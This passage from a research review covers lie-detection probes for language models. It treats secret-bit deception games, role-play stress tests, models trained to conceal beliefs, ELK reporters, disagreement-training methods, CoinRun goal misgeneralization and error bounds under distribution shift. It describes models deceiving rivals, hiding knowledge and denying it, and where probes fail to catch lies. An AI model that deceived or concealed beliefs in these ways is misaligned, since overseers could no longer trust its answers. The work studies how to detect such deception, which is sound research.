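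A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt. Jayabahu tested this with a version in which the model must work out the bit by comparing two quantities, such as the number of items in two queues. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe fitted on both roles stayed at chance through layer 16, then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests the later activations contain the result of a calculation. But in a repeat run of this version, the model deceived only 54.5% of rivals and gave only 73.3% of allies the right answer. Three attempts to teach the full game with rewards failed.

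The probe fitted on both roles did not always work on this version either. When Jayabahu applied one from the stated-bit game, unchanged, to a reward-trained Gemma that had to infer the bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although a newly fitted probe could reach 1.000. This may be a second case of aliasing. In the original game, "the bit is 1" and "the prompt says the bit is 1" were true on exactly the same trials, and adding rivals did not separate them.

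A probe can read the bit from the activations even if the model doesn't believe it or use it. Jayabahu tried to make the reward-trained Gemma tell rivals the truth by adding the better probe's direction to its activations. This worked in at most 2 of 1,000 answers. In the Gemma that was only instructed to deceive, the ally-fitted probe's direction affected the answers more than the better probe's did, so the probe that best detects the truth may not find the direction that most affects the model's behaviour.

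### Truth probes on other material

Jayabahu does not claim that perfect aliasing caused any published failure of a lie detector. Outside a designed game, two candidate labels usually agree on most cases without agreeing on all of them. For example, researchers often instruct a model to be honest in half the cases and to lie in the other half, then label each case by its instruction. If the model lies in a share d_h of the first half and a share d_d of the second, the labels "told to lie" and "lied" agree in a share

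$$\gamma=\tfrac12\big[(1-d_h)+d_d\big]$$

of the cases. In Jayabahu's game, Llama-3.1-8B lied in 11.8% and 68.8% of them, so the labels agreed 78.5% of the time. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions perfectly, and its labels agreed every time. The more obedient the model, the harder it is to tell a probe for lying from a probe for instructions to lie.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well truth probes trained on one kind of statement work on others. The five kinds were definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes scored above 0.95 on held-out examples of the kind they were trained on and also did well on the other four.

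The same probes scored about 0.55, close to chance, on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changes its answer to flatter a user who claims expertise. In the other, which Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted lying, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. False statements then match what the user expects and count as honest, while true statements count as lies. On this set, a probe that detects literal truth would score near 0 and a probe that detects whether a statement matches the user's expectations would score near 1, so 0.55 fits neither reading.

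In the other direction, a probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements. This may be partly because every statement labeled honest in the inverted set is literally false. A probe can fit that set by detecting falsehood, and it would then rank ordinary statements backwards.

A probe trained on all the kinds of example at once did well on every one of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a general direction for truthfulness, which training on one kind of example can miss. This is good news for lie detection, but "general" here covers only the kinds they included, and they warn that new types of deception may still evade a broadly trained probe.

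They also found a measure that predicts how well a probe will carry over. Let w_A and w_B be the weights of two probes, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations on the test data, which records how they vary together. The measure is

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

The correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data works like an agreement rate for scores. It accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between kinds of statement. The ordinary cosine, which measures the angle between the two probes' weights and does not use the test data, accounted for 56%. Calculating the correlation requires no labels once both probes are trained, but training the second probe requires labels for the new kind of statement.

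Adding background text to a prompt can change the direction that separates true from false. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared the directions with and without background text in four models. The two were almost at right angles in early layers and closer together in middle layers, but never coincided. A probe fitted without background text may therefore do worse when a prompt includes some, even if the model still separates true from false.

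Probes for everyday objects have similar problems. The image probes that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained without any example of their concept had similar weights and accuracy to the ordinary probes. The average cosine similarity between the two kinds of probe for the same concept was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". This suggests that the two kinds detect many of the same things, though the results of Ying and colleagues are a reason not to rely heavily on ordinary cosine similarity.

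### Lie detectors and role-play

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight probes from earlier work on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers from three models. Each question has a correct answer, which the model gave as a normal assistant, and a false answer, which it gave in character.

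Most of the earlier probes separated the correct answers from the false ones well. However, every false answer came after an instruction to play a character and every correct answer came after the standard instructions, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues placed both kinds of answer after the same character instructions. They also built a test in which the wrong answer obeys a formatting rule and the right one breaks it. For example, when the model is asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the wrong answer is "[11]" and the right one is "(13)".

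The table shows the AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B of three earlier probes and a new one by von Klinski and colleagues. The probe in the second row, from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), reads the model's activations while the model answers a question about whether it lied in its previous reply.

| Training data | Original instructions | Same character instructions | Right answer breaks the rule |
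|---|---|---|---|
| the same facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The score of the probe in the third row barely changed when both answers followed the same character instructions. Its training data paired honest and dishonest replies to identical prompts, so the prompt could not reveal the label. It still failed the test with the formatting rule. Only one earlier probe scored above 0.5 on that test, and that probe had ranked the original role-play answers backwards, with a score of 0.196.

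The new probe's training data included yes/no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. Von Klinski and colleagues inserted both answers and labelled each by whether it was factually correct, which separated truth from following the instruction. This is the same remedy as adding rival trials to the secret-bit game.

The perfect score on the formatting test is weak evidence, because the training data was designed to remove the problem it tests for. The role-play scores are better evidence, because the probe had no role-play in its training data and still scored at least 0.900 on all three models, with either arrangement of the instructions.

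There are probably other explanations for what the probe detects. On Gemma 4, a newer model, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and on two similar tests that von Klinski and colleagues built, but it scored only 0.171 when both role-play answers followed the character's instructions. Something the researchers had not thought to test must have misled it.

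These scores also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant, even when the character the model is playing would believe it. A probe that tracked the character's beliefs would fail their tests, but someone studying role-play might want such a probe.

### When nobody is sure what the model believes

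A model can give a false answer without lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might now believe it, or it might have learned the reply as a reflex. If researchers label such answers as lies, they may be testing a lie detector on something other than lies.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to avoid this by training 13 models to conceal something they write openly in their private reasoning. One was trained to assume that the user is female. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

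Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. Guessing would score 0.5. Two probes and a detector based on the probabilities of the models' replies typically scored 0.81 to 0.85 when the models were instructed to lie. The same three detectors scored 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to conceal something. Another language model that read those models' private reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favors it because the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm what the models believed.

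They acknowledge that this is circular, because showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that some method can detect, which might leave out the lies that matter most.

### The two reporters

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a theoretical version of this problem. They imagine an AI system trained to predict what cameras will show, so that people can choose actions whose predicted results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras, so that the video looks fine whatever is really happening. The system may "know" about the tampering, in the sense that it uses the tampering to predict the video. This knowledge is latent, meaning that it helps the system explain its observations but never appears in them.

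In their example, the system guards a diamond, and people would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there. They train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions from the system's internal state, which we can call z. They supply the correct answers for cases simple enough to judge from the video. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

$$R_{\text{direct}}(q,z)=\text{the answer to } q \text{ according to } z$$

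$$R_{\text{human}}(q,z)=\text{a person's answer to } q \text{ after watching the video predicted from } z$$

The first is called the direct translator and the second the human simulator. They give the same answer whenever a person would judge correctly from the video, which includes every training case if the labels are right. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

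The human simulator may also be easier to learn. It needs a model of how people interpret video, while the direct translator has to convert the system's possibly unfamiliar internal concepts into human ones. Nobody knows which is simpler in general. This matters because if the direct translator is simpler, ordinary training with a bias towards simplicity might find it without any special method.

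One proposal is to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the system's internal state, since the human simulator uses only the part that determines the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary with the internal state without reporting what the system knows.

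Some evidence from real models is encouraging. Jayabahu describes a 2024 experiment by Mallen and colleagues, who fitted probes where a model answered truthfully and then applied them where it did not. In the middle layers the probes usually gave the correct answer, while in later layers they sometimes followed the model's output. Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes behaved similarly. So a probe can pick up the truth even when its training labels match both the truth and the model's answer, but only checks against known answers showed which layers to trust.

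### Choosing cases that separate the readings

Researchers should list what else a probe could be detecting, then fit and test the probe on cases where that alternative and the intended property differ. For a truth probe, this means including true answers that break an instruction and false answers that follow one. Such cases can be scarce in a random sample. If two labels agree 99% of the time, it takes about 2,500 examples to get 25 on which they differ, so it is usually better to construct these cases.

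Labels for those cases may be harder to get than the cases themselves. In the secret-bit game, Jayabahu chose the bit and so knew the truth on every rival trial. A company monitoring a model it has never caught lying has no labelled lies from that model. In the diamond example, the two reporters disagree on exactly the cases that people judge wrongly from the video. People could stage their own thefts and label those correctly, but a reporter trained on staged thefts might still fail to report one that they had not imagined.

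These tests can only check alternative readings that somebody has already thought of. Jayabahu's codes and rival trials separated truth from the printed letter and from the prescribed answer, but not from what the prompt said. Von Klinski and colleagues tested three alternatives and found signs of a fourth. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to generate alternatives automatically, by training classifiers that fit the same labels but disagree on new inputs.

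## Smiling faces labelled HAPPY, and training classifiers to disagree

Suppose every smiling face in a training set has the word "HAPPY" printed across it, and every unsmiling face has the word "SAD". A network that labels these pictures correctly may be using the face or the word. Aligned AI, Armstrong's start-up, built a test around this ambiguity in 2022 and described it in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. To pass, an algorithm must find both the classifier that uses the face and the one that uses the word.

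The test is a small version of what Armstrong calls concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines this as taking a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training context and extending it safely to a more general one. The thought experiment about small black dogs and black rocks posed the same problem.

### The HappyFaces benchmark

In the labelled images, the expression and the word always match. The unlabelled images include all four combinations, so some show a smile with "SAD" or a straight face with "HAPPY". Aligned AI calls these mismatched images cross-type images, and their share of the unlabelled set the mix rate. The algorithm gets no information about which combination an unlabelled image shows or what the two features are.

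Anyone who knew the features could crop each picture into a face and a word and train one classifier on each part. A reader who asked about this was told it would be cheating. Another reader objected that a customer would want a safety product to include such knowledge. Aligned AI agreed, and said the benchmark was a toy model of a tool for monitoring classifiers already in use, which would add to the work of engineers who know the subject.

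The score is the two classifiers' average accuracy on a separate set with equal numbers of the four combinations. An algorithm that returned the word classifier twice would be right on 100% of the words and 50% of the expressions, for an average of 75%, so only a score above 75% shows any success at separating the features. The two targets are the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers exceed 90% accuracy, and the average score over mix rates from 0% to 30%.

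Aligned AI reported a score of 92.5% at a mix rate of 10% and an average of 0.903 over the whole range. The results came from the company's own benchmark and a method it had not yet published, so they show that the task is feasible but not how to do it.

### Fitting the labels and disagreeing elsewhere

Two published methods from the same year show how such an algorithm can work. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced DivDis, which has four steps:

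1. Build a network with a shared body and two or more "heads", which are small classifiers that each give their own label.
2. Train every head to fit the labelled images.
3. During the same training, penalize the heads if one head's answers on the unlabelled images help to predict another's.
4. Find the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most, have a person label a few of them, and keep the head with the most correct answers.

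Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced D-BAT, which trains separate networks one after another. The first gets ordinary training. The second has to fit the same labels, but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled images. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to "happy" for an image x, the penalty is

$$A(x)=-\ln\big(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)\,p_2\big)$$

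The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that the two networks would give different labels if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities. Training minimizes the usual error on the labelled images plus α times the penalty, where α is a weight the engineer sets.

Suppose an image shows a smiling face with the word "SAD". The first network relies on the word and gives "happy" a probability of 0.1. If the second network also relies on the word and gives 0.1, the probability that their labels differ is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the penalty is 1.71. If the second network relies on the face and gives 0.9, that probability rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and the penalty falls to 0.20. Both networks can still classify every labelled image correctly.

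DivDis penalizes the mutual information between two heads, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

$$I=\sum_{a,b}P(a,b)\,\ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

P(a,b) is the probability, averaged over the unlabelled images, that the first head answers a and the second answers b. The sum is zero if the answers are statistically independent, and it is equally high whether one head always copies the other or always contradicts it.

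The table compares the penalties for three possible second classifiers when the first classifies images by the word. Half of the unlabelled images are cross-type, "happy" and "sad" are equally common, and every classifier gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9.

| Second classifier | D-BAT penalty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| goes by the word | 1.71 | 0.22 |
| goes by the face | 0.96 | 0.00 |
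| reverses the word on unlabelled images | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The classifier in the last row is useless because it still depends only on the word. It can also fit the labelled images if something like picture quality reveals which set an image came from. Lee and colleagues chose mutual information to avoid rewarding this kind of disagreement. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that the second network in D-BAT may learn to tell the two sets apart if that is easier than learning a new feature.

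### The right amount of disagreement

If every unlabelled image is instead cross-type, the face classifier contradicts the word classifier on all of them. Its D-BAT penalty is then the lowest in the table, 0.20, but its mutual information is 0.22, no better than a copy's. Pagliardini and colleagues raised this as an objection to DivDis. They showed on a similar toy problem that minimizing mutual information would select the wrong boundary between the classes, while maximizing disagreement would select the right one.

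Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that D-BAT and DivDis each work best with a different mix of unlabelled images. They proved for a simple two-dimensional task that D-BAT's penalty recovers the intended classifier when the shortcut is wrong on every unlabelled input, and that DivDis's does so when it is wrong on half of them. They then tested both methods on pictures that join a handwritten digit to a car or a truck. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the mix differed from the one that suited the method best.

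This explains why low mix rates are hard for DivDis. At a mix rate of 10%, with the same probabilities as before, the mutual information between the word and face classifiers is 0.14. A head that differed from the word classifier on a random half of the images would score 0, so the penalty favours that head over the face classifier. In practice nobody knows the mix rate before finding the features, so it is hard to choose between the methods in advance.

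### Results from 2022

The table gives accuracy with ordinary training and with each method. In the first four tasks, the researchers made the shortcut match the label perfectly in training.

| Task | Method | Ordinary training | With disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| water or land bird, worst group | DivDis | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| digits whose colour matches their shape | D-BAT | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| coat or dress, joined to a digit | D-BAT | 52.9% | 94.8% |
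| car or truck, joined to a digit | D-BAT | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| tumour images from a new hospital | D-BAT | 80.3% | 93.1% |
| 65 kinds of everyday object | D-BAT | 50.4% | 51.1% |

In the bird task, every training picture showed a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. The "worst group" is the combination of bird and background that the classifier handles worst. Lee and colleagues also trained two networks separately and used the same labelled queries to choose between them. The chosen network scored only 36.0% on its worst group, presumably because both networks had learned the background. Most of the method's improvement therefore comes from the penalty.

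The bird result also came from favourable data. The unlabelled pictures came from a set in which each kind of bird appears on water half the time, the mix that suits DivDis best.

Chest X-rays contain a naturally occurring shortcut. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in their chest, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. On patients without drains, DivDis raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.717 to 0.737. However, Lee and colleagues had selected the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which requires knowing about the shortcut beforehand.

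The tumour result is more impressive because nobody had planted a shortcut in those tissue images, and agreement-on-the-line failed on them. D-BAT still scored 88.8% when its unlabelled images came from a different hospital than the test images. However, Pagliardini and colleagues used labelled validation images to set the penalty's weight, α, and the best value for this task was one millionth. They explain that too strong a penalty can force the second network to give wrong answers just to differ from the first.

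### More than two classifiers fit

The labels in HappyFaces cover only two of the four combinations of word and face. The other two can each be classified either way, so 2² = 4 classifiers fit the labels. One uses only the word, and another uses only the face. A third outputs "happy" only if both are happy, and a fourth outputs "happy" if either is.

The "both" and "either" classifiers disagree on every cross-type image, just as the word and face classifiers do, so the D-BAT penalty is the same for each pair. Mutual information distinguishes the pairs slightly better. With half the images cross-type and every answer certain, it is 0 for the word and face classifiers and about 0.08 for "both" and "either". DivDis also has an optional penalty that keeps each head's share of "happy" answers near a chosen figure, which would penalise "both" if that figure were one half.

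A single label also isn't enough to identify the right classifier. If a person labels a smiling face marked "SAD" as happy, that rules out the "word" and "both" classifiers but leaves the "face" and "either" classifiers. Separating those two requires a second label, for a straight face marked "HAPPY". If an algorithm offers only two candidates, the one that matches the first label could therefore still be wrong.

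One reader of the benchmark suggested that clustering the unlabelled images would be a simple way to build the two classifiers, but said that if this didn't work well, it might be a sign that preparing for every possible split requires more than two. With four yes/no features that always match in training, there are 16 combinations and labels for only two, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 classifiers fit the labels, too many for any practical number of heads to cover.

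The evidence on adding heads is mixed. Lee and colleagues used images made of four small pictures, each equally predictive of the label. Moving from two heads to four raised the best accuracy on the house-number picture from 66.5% to 75.1%, but only from 51.5% to 53.4% on the hardest picture, where guessing gives 50%. Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from using more than two classifiers.

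They also found that using the second-best choice of architecture and pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. By changing the unlabelled data, they could make one architecture succeed while another did no better than guessing, or the reverse. Disagreement training therefore still relies on an inductive bias to make "face" a more likely second answer than something arbitrary.

### Images that separate the features

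If the mix rate is zero, the word and the face match in every unlabelled image too, so a penalty for agreeing on those images can't separate them. Benoit and colleagues found that both methods fall to chance as the mix rate approaches zero. Pagliardini and colleagues' proof that D-BAT finds a second feature also assumes that the unlabelled data combine the features in new ways.

The new combinations don't have to involve the objects in the final test. For the pictures of cars and trucks, Pagliardini and colleagues also tried unlabelled pictures that joined digits to frogs, cats and other things. Accuracy reached 58.0%, compared with 73.3% when the unlabelled pictures showed cars and trucks. For coats and dresses, the equivalent change lowered accuracy much less, from 94.8% to 89.0%.

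Aligned AI says it eventually aims to develop a method that can find the ambiguity from a single image, or from a hypothetical image that the algorithm predicts. Such a method would answer the objection well, but generating useful images is difficult. Pagliardini and colleagues generated useful examples for points on a plane by searching near each training point for a place where two classifiers disagreed. They report that this doesn't work for deep networks on complex inputs, because tiny changes to an image can usually make the classifiers disagree without involving a new feature.

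### The coin at the end of the level

The same ambiguity can affect what a system does as well as how it labels things. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program, called an agent, to control the character by rewarding it for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

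When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. To test whether its goal was to reach the end wall, they made the wall passable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the component that predicts future reward gave its highest values at the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no clear difference to those values. So two parts of the same agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

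Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to reach coins anywhere. Both changes reward the agent in cases where the two goals differ, which is equivalent to labelling some cross-type images.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) claim to have solved the problem in *CoinRun* without any rewards from the new levels. Their agent first spent 50 steps exploring each of 50 levels where the coin had been moved. Aligned AI's ACE algorithm compared what the agent saw with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training, and produced two candidate goals that corresponded to "go right" and "get the coin". A person could then choose between two pictures, one typical of each goal. The agent trained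 for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, with the chosen goal as its reward.

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| simple rule that always moves right | 55.50% |
| standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent did little better than the simple rule, which gets many coins by accident. The ACE agent beat the rule by a margin more than four times as large, and Armstrong and colleagues show it turning back for a coin that the standard agent had passed. This is evidence that the ACE agent pursued the coin.

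Calling the problem "solved" is still too strong, because the agent missed the coin in 28% of levels. It is unclear how many of those levels were too hard, since there is no score for an agent rewarded for reaching moved coins. Some of the improvement may come from the extra practice on the new levels. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't examine the step that produced the two goals. The percentages are not comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

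### Choosing between the candidates

A person can easily choose between two classifiers when a pair of images makes the difference obvious. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated an old and probably untrue story about a network that was meant to detect tanks but learned the weather. They trained a classifier on tanks photographed on bright days and forests on dark days, and it learned brightness. Their algorithm then found a second classifier, and the two images on which the classifiers disagreed most were enough to show a person that the second classifier detected tanks. A reader who asked how the algorithm worked was told that a forthcoming paper would give the details.

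A person who is fooled by the disputed case will choose the wrong classifier. In the diamond example from the previous section, someone who judged from the video whether the diamond had been stolen would keep the human simulator and reject the direct translator. Finding the disagreement helps only if the person can get better information, for example by going to look at the diamond.

The agent that pursued the average of both goals got more coins than the standard agent, without needing a judge. This cautious approach works when the same actions can serve both goals, as when the character collects the coin on its way to the right. A classifier shown a smiling "SAD" face can't choose a label that matches both the expression and the word, but it can decline to answer.

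In his 2026 posts on "value generalisation", Armstrong turns to cases where a pair of pictures would not be enough. He argues that people handle a new moral situation by noticing that it is unfamiliar, picking out the concepts that matter and weighing them. He thinks language models are good at the weighing but depend on a description that already contains the right concepts, and that a slanted description can make a loving relationship sound like slavery, or make slavery sound ideal. He wants to build the missing abilities into AI systems explicitly. He concedes that this would probably make the systems more capable in general, so he argues it is safer to start with weak ones.

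He has not published the method, so no one can test it yet. He says it should be possible to test, and to some extent prove, that such a system generalizes human values at least as well as any person would. But he also says values, unlike empirical concepts, have no ground truth in the world to check against. The test would then have to rely on people's judgments about unfamiliar cases, and people may disagree about those too.

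## A bound from the most disagreeing classifier

If we can run both classifiers on the new inputs, we can count their disagreements. We can't do this when one of them is the true concept, because we can't run it and may not have labels for the new inputs. A network's rate of disagreement with the true concept is its error rate, so the problem is to bound a network's error on new inputs without labels for them.

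Comparing the network with retrained copies can miss errors, because they may all make the same mistakes, as the copies of BERT did on passive sentences. It is safer to look for a classifier that agrees with the network on old inputs and disagrees with it as much as possible on new ones. If that classifier rarely disagrees with the network on new inputs, and the true concept disagrees no more often, then the network is rarely wrong on them.

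Here, ε_old(f,g) and ε_new(f,g) are the shares of old and new inputs on which f and g give different labels. The old inputs come from the training distribution.

### The worst pair in a class

The older theory comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They take a hypothesis class H, such as all networks with a given architecture, and ask how much the disagreement between any two of its members can change when the inputs change. Their measure is the HΔH-divergence:

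$$d_{H\Delta H}=2\,\sup_{h,h'\in H}\big|\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h,h')-\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h,h')\big|$$

The "sup" is in effect a maximum over all pairs of classifiers in H. The Δ stands for symmetric difference, which here is the set of inputs that exactly one classifier in a pair labels "yes".

The disagreement between any two members of H therefore changes by at most half the divergence. If half the divergence is 5 percentage points and two members disagree on 1% of old inputs, they disagree on at most 6% of new ones.

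To turn this into a bound on error, let h* be the member of H with the lowest combined error on old and new inputs, and call that combined error λ. Wherever a classifier h is wrong, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree. So the new error of h is at most the new error of h* plus ε_new(h,h*). That disagreement is at most ε_old(h,h*) plus half the divergence, and ε_old(h,h*) is at most the sum of the two classifiers' old errors. Putting these together gives

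$$\text{err}_{\text{new}}(h)\;\le\;\text{err}_{\text{old}}(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}+\lambda$$

With an old error of 2%, half the divergence at 5% and λ at 1%, the new error is at most 8%.

For neural networks, the bound is usually too loose to be useful. Suppose one network detects tumours, and a second gives the same answers on images from the old hospitals but the opposite answers on images from a new hospital. If H contains both, their disagreement rate rises from 0% on the old images to 100% on the new ones, so half the divergence is 100%. The bound then doesn't rule out any error rate on the new images for any network in H.

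The terms are also hard to compute. Nobody can search all pairs of networks, so the worst pair found gives only a lower estimate of the divergence, but the bound requires an upper one. Measuring λ requires labels from the new distribution. Estimating the divergence from samples adds another term, which grows with the VC dimension of H (the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way). With a VC dimension of 10,000 and a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution, this term alone is about 215 percentage points at 95% confidence. Networks with millions of parameters can have much higher VC dimensions.

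Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, surveyed 25 papers with bounds of this general kind and found that none had computed the full value of its bound. They adapted four of the bounds and computed them for two image tasks that met favourable assumptions. All four exceeded 100%. Using part of the training data to predict roughly where training would end up brought some of them below 100%. The tightest bound that needed no labels from the new distribution used importance weighting, so it applies only if the new inputs lie within the support of the old distribution.

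### Disagreement discrepancy

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, get a much tighter bound by fixing one member of the pair. They bound the error of a single network h, so they need to search only for the classifier that disagrees with it most. They define the disagreement discrepancy between h and another classifier c as

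$$\Delta(h,c)=\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h,c)-\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h,c)$$

Let y* be the true labelling. The error of h is its disagreement with y*, so by definition

$$\text{err}_{\text{new}}(h)=\text{err}_{\text{old}}(h)+\Delta(h,y^*)$$

We can't measure the last term, but we can train a classifier c, which Rosenfeld and Garg call a critic, to make Δ(h,c) as large as possible. If the discrepancy with the true labels is no larger than the critic's, then

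$$\text{err}_{\text{new}}(h)\;\le\;\text{err}_{\text{old}}(h)+\Delta(h,c)$$

Suppose the network is wrong on 2% of old inputs, and the most disagreeing classifier differs from it on 3% of old inputs and 21% of new ones. The network's error on new inputs is then at most 2 + 21 − 3 = 20%.

These rates come from samples, so the full bound adds a term for sampling error. With n_old labelled old inputs, n_new unlabelled new inputs and a permitted failure probability δ, it is

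$$\sqrt{\frac{(n_{\text{old}}+4\,n_{\text{new}})\,\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{old}}\,n_{\text{new}}}}$$

With 10,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.01, this term adds 3.4 percentage points, raising the example's bound to 23.4%. Some of the shifts that Rosenfeld and Garg tested had as few as 68 new inputs. With 68, the term would add 18.7 points, raising the bound to 38.7%. The inputs used to measure the critic's disagreement must also be separate from those used to train it.

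The result limits the network's error rate only over the distribution that supplied the unlabelled sample. It doesn't identify which inputs the network gets wrong. If one kind of input makes up 20% of that distribution, the network could be wrong on every input of that kind and still satisfy a 20% bound. Bounding the error rate on inputs from another hospital would require a new sample and a new critic.

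In the secret-bit game, researchers could have used such a bound to see that they shouldn't trust the ally-fitted probe on rivals. Training a linear critic on ally trials and unlabelled rival trials could probably produce something close to the probe fitted on both roles. The bound on the ally-fitted probe's error would then be close to 100%.

### How strong the critic should be

The critic is a linear classifier that takes as input either the network's final features or its logits, the raw scores for each label. If the critic could be any classifier, it could agree with the network on old inputs and disagree on every new input outside the old support, so the bound would be near 100% for most large shifts. If the critic is too limited, it may disagree with the network less than the true labels do, and the bound will be too low.

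Rosenfeld and Garg argue that linear critics are strong enough. Nobody chose the true labels to contradict the network, and worst-case labels would give it an accuracy of 0%, which doesn't happen in practice. Earlier experiments suggest that simple classifiers on a trained network's features can do well after a shift. So if every reasonably simple labelling that fits the old data gives the network a low error on the new data, they consider a low error more likely than a very complicated true labelling. This bias towards simplicity is one of the kinds of added assumption that the counting example in the first section showed to be necessary.

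By the definition of Δ, assuming that the true labels are no worse than the critic is equivalent to assuming the bound itself, apart from sampling error, so the conclusion is no safer than the assumption. The proof is useful because it lets us think about when the assumption is likely to fail, which is much harder for methods whose only support is that they have worked so far.

One case where the bound is likely to fail is domain-adversarial training, which adjusts a network's features so that a classifier can't use them to tell old inputs from new ones. A critic with a large discrepancy could be used to tell them apart, by guessing that an input is new whenever the critic and the network disagree. In the earlier example, this rule would be right for 21% of new inputs and 97% of old ones, an average of 59%. Training that pushes this average towards 50% also prevents the critic from finding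 much discrepancy, even if the network's error is high.

### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image collections, including objects, satellite photographs and tissue scans. They compared it with methods that estimate error from the network's confidence, such as ATC and COT. ATC picks a confidence threshold so that the share of old inputs below it matches the old error rate, then estimates the new error rate as the share of new inputs below it. COT compares the network's confidence scores on new inputs with the labels of old ones.

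In the table, a method "holds" when the true error is no higher than the figure it gives. The first two columns of results are for networks trained without domain-adversarial methods.

| Method | Average distance from true error | Held | Held after domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.7 points | 30.0% | 18.3% |
| COT | 6.9 points | 25.6% | 18.3% |
| critic on features | 28.1 points | 100% | 100% |
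| critic on logits | 15.0 points | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| critic on logits, no sampling term | 8.3 points | 75.6% | 41.7% |

The bound from the critic on logits held in 98.9% of cases, close to the 99% implied by δ = 0.01. But it was on average 15 points from the true error, so a network with a true error of 10% might get a bound of 25%. This might be enough to rule out a very high error, but not to choose between two good networks. As expected, the bound was less reliable after domain-adversarial training, when it held in only three quarters of cases.

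ATC and COT aim for accurate estimates, so judging them by how often they hold as bounds is a little unfair. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried raising ATC's error estimates by a fixed amount learned from the other datasets. The adjusted estimates held in 94.4% of cases, and their average distance was 15 points, the same as the critic's. When they failed, they overstated accuracy by almost 9 points on average, compared with 0.1 points for the critic.

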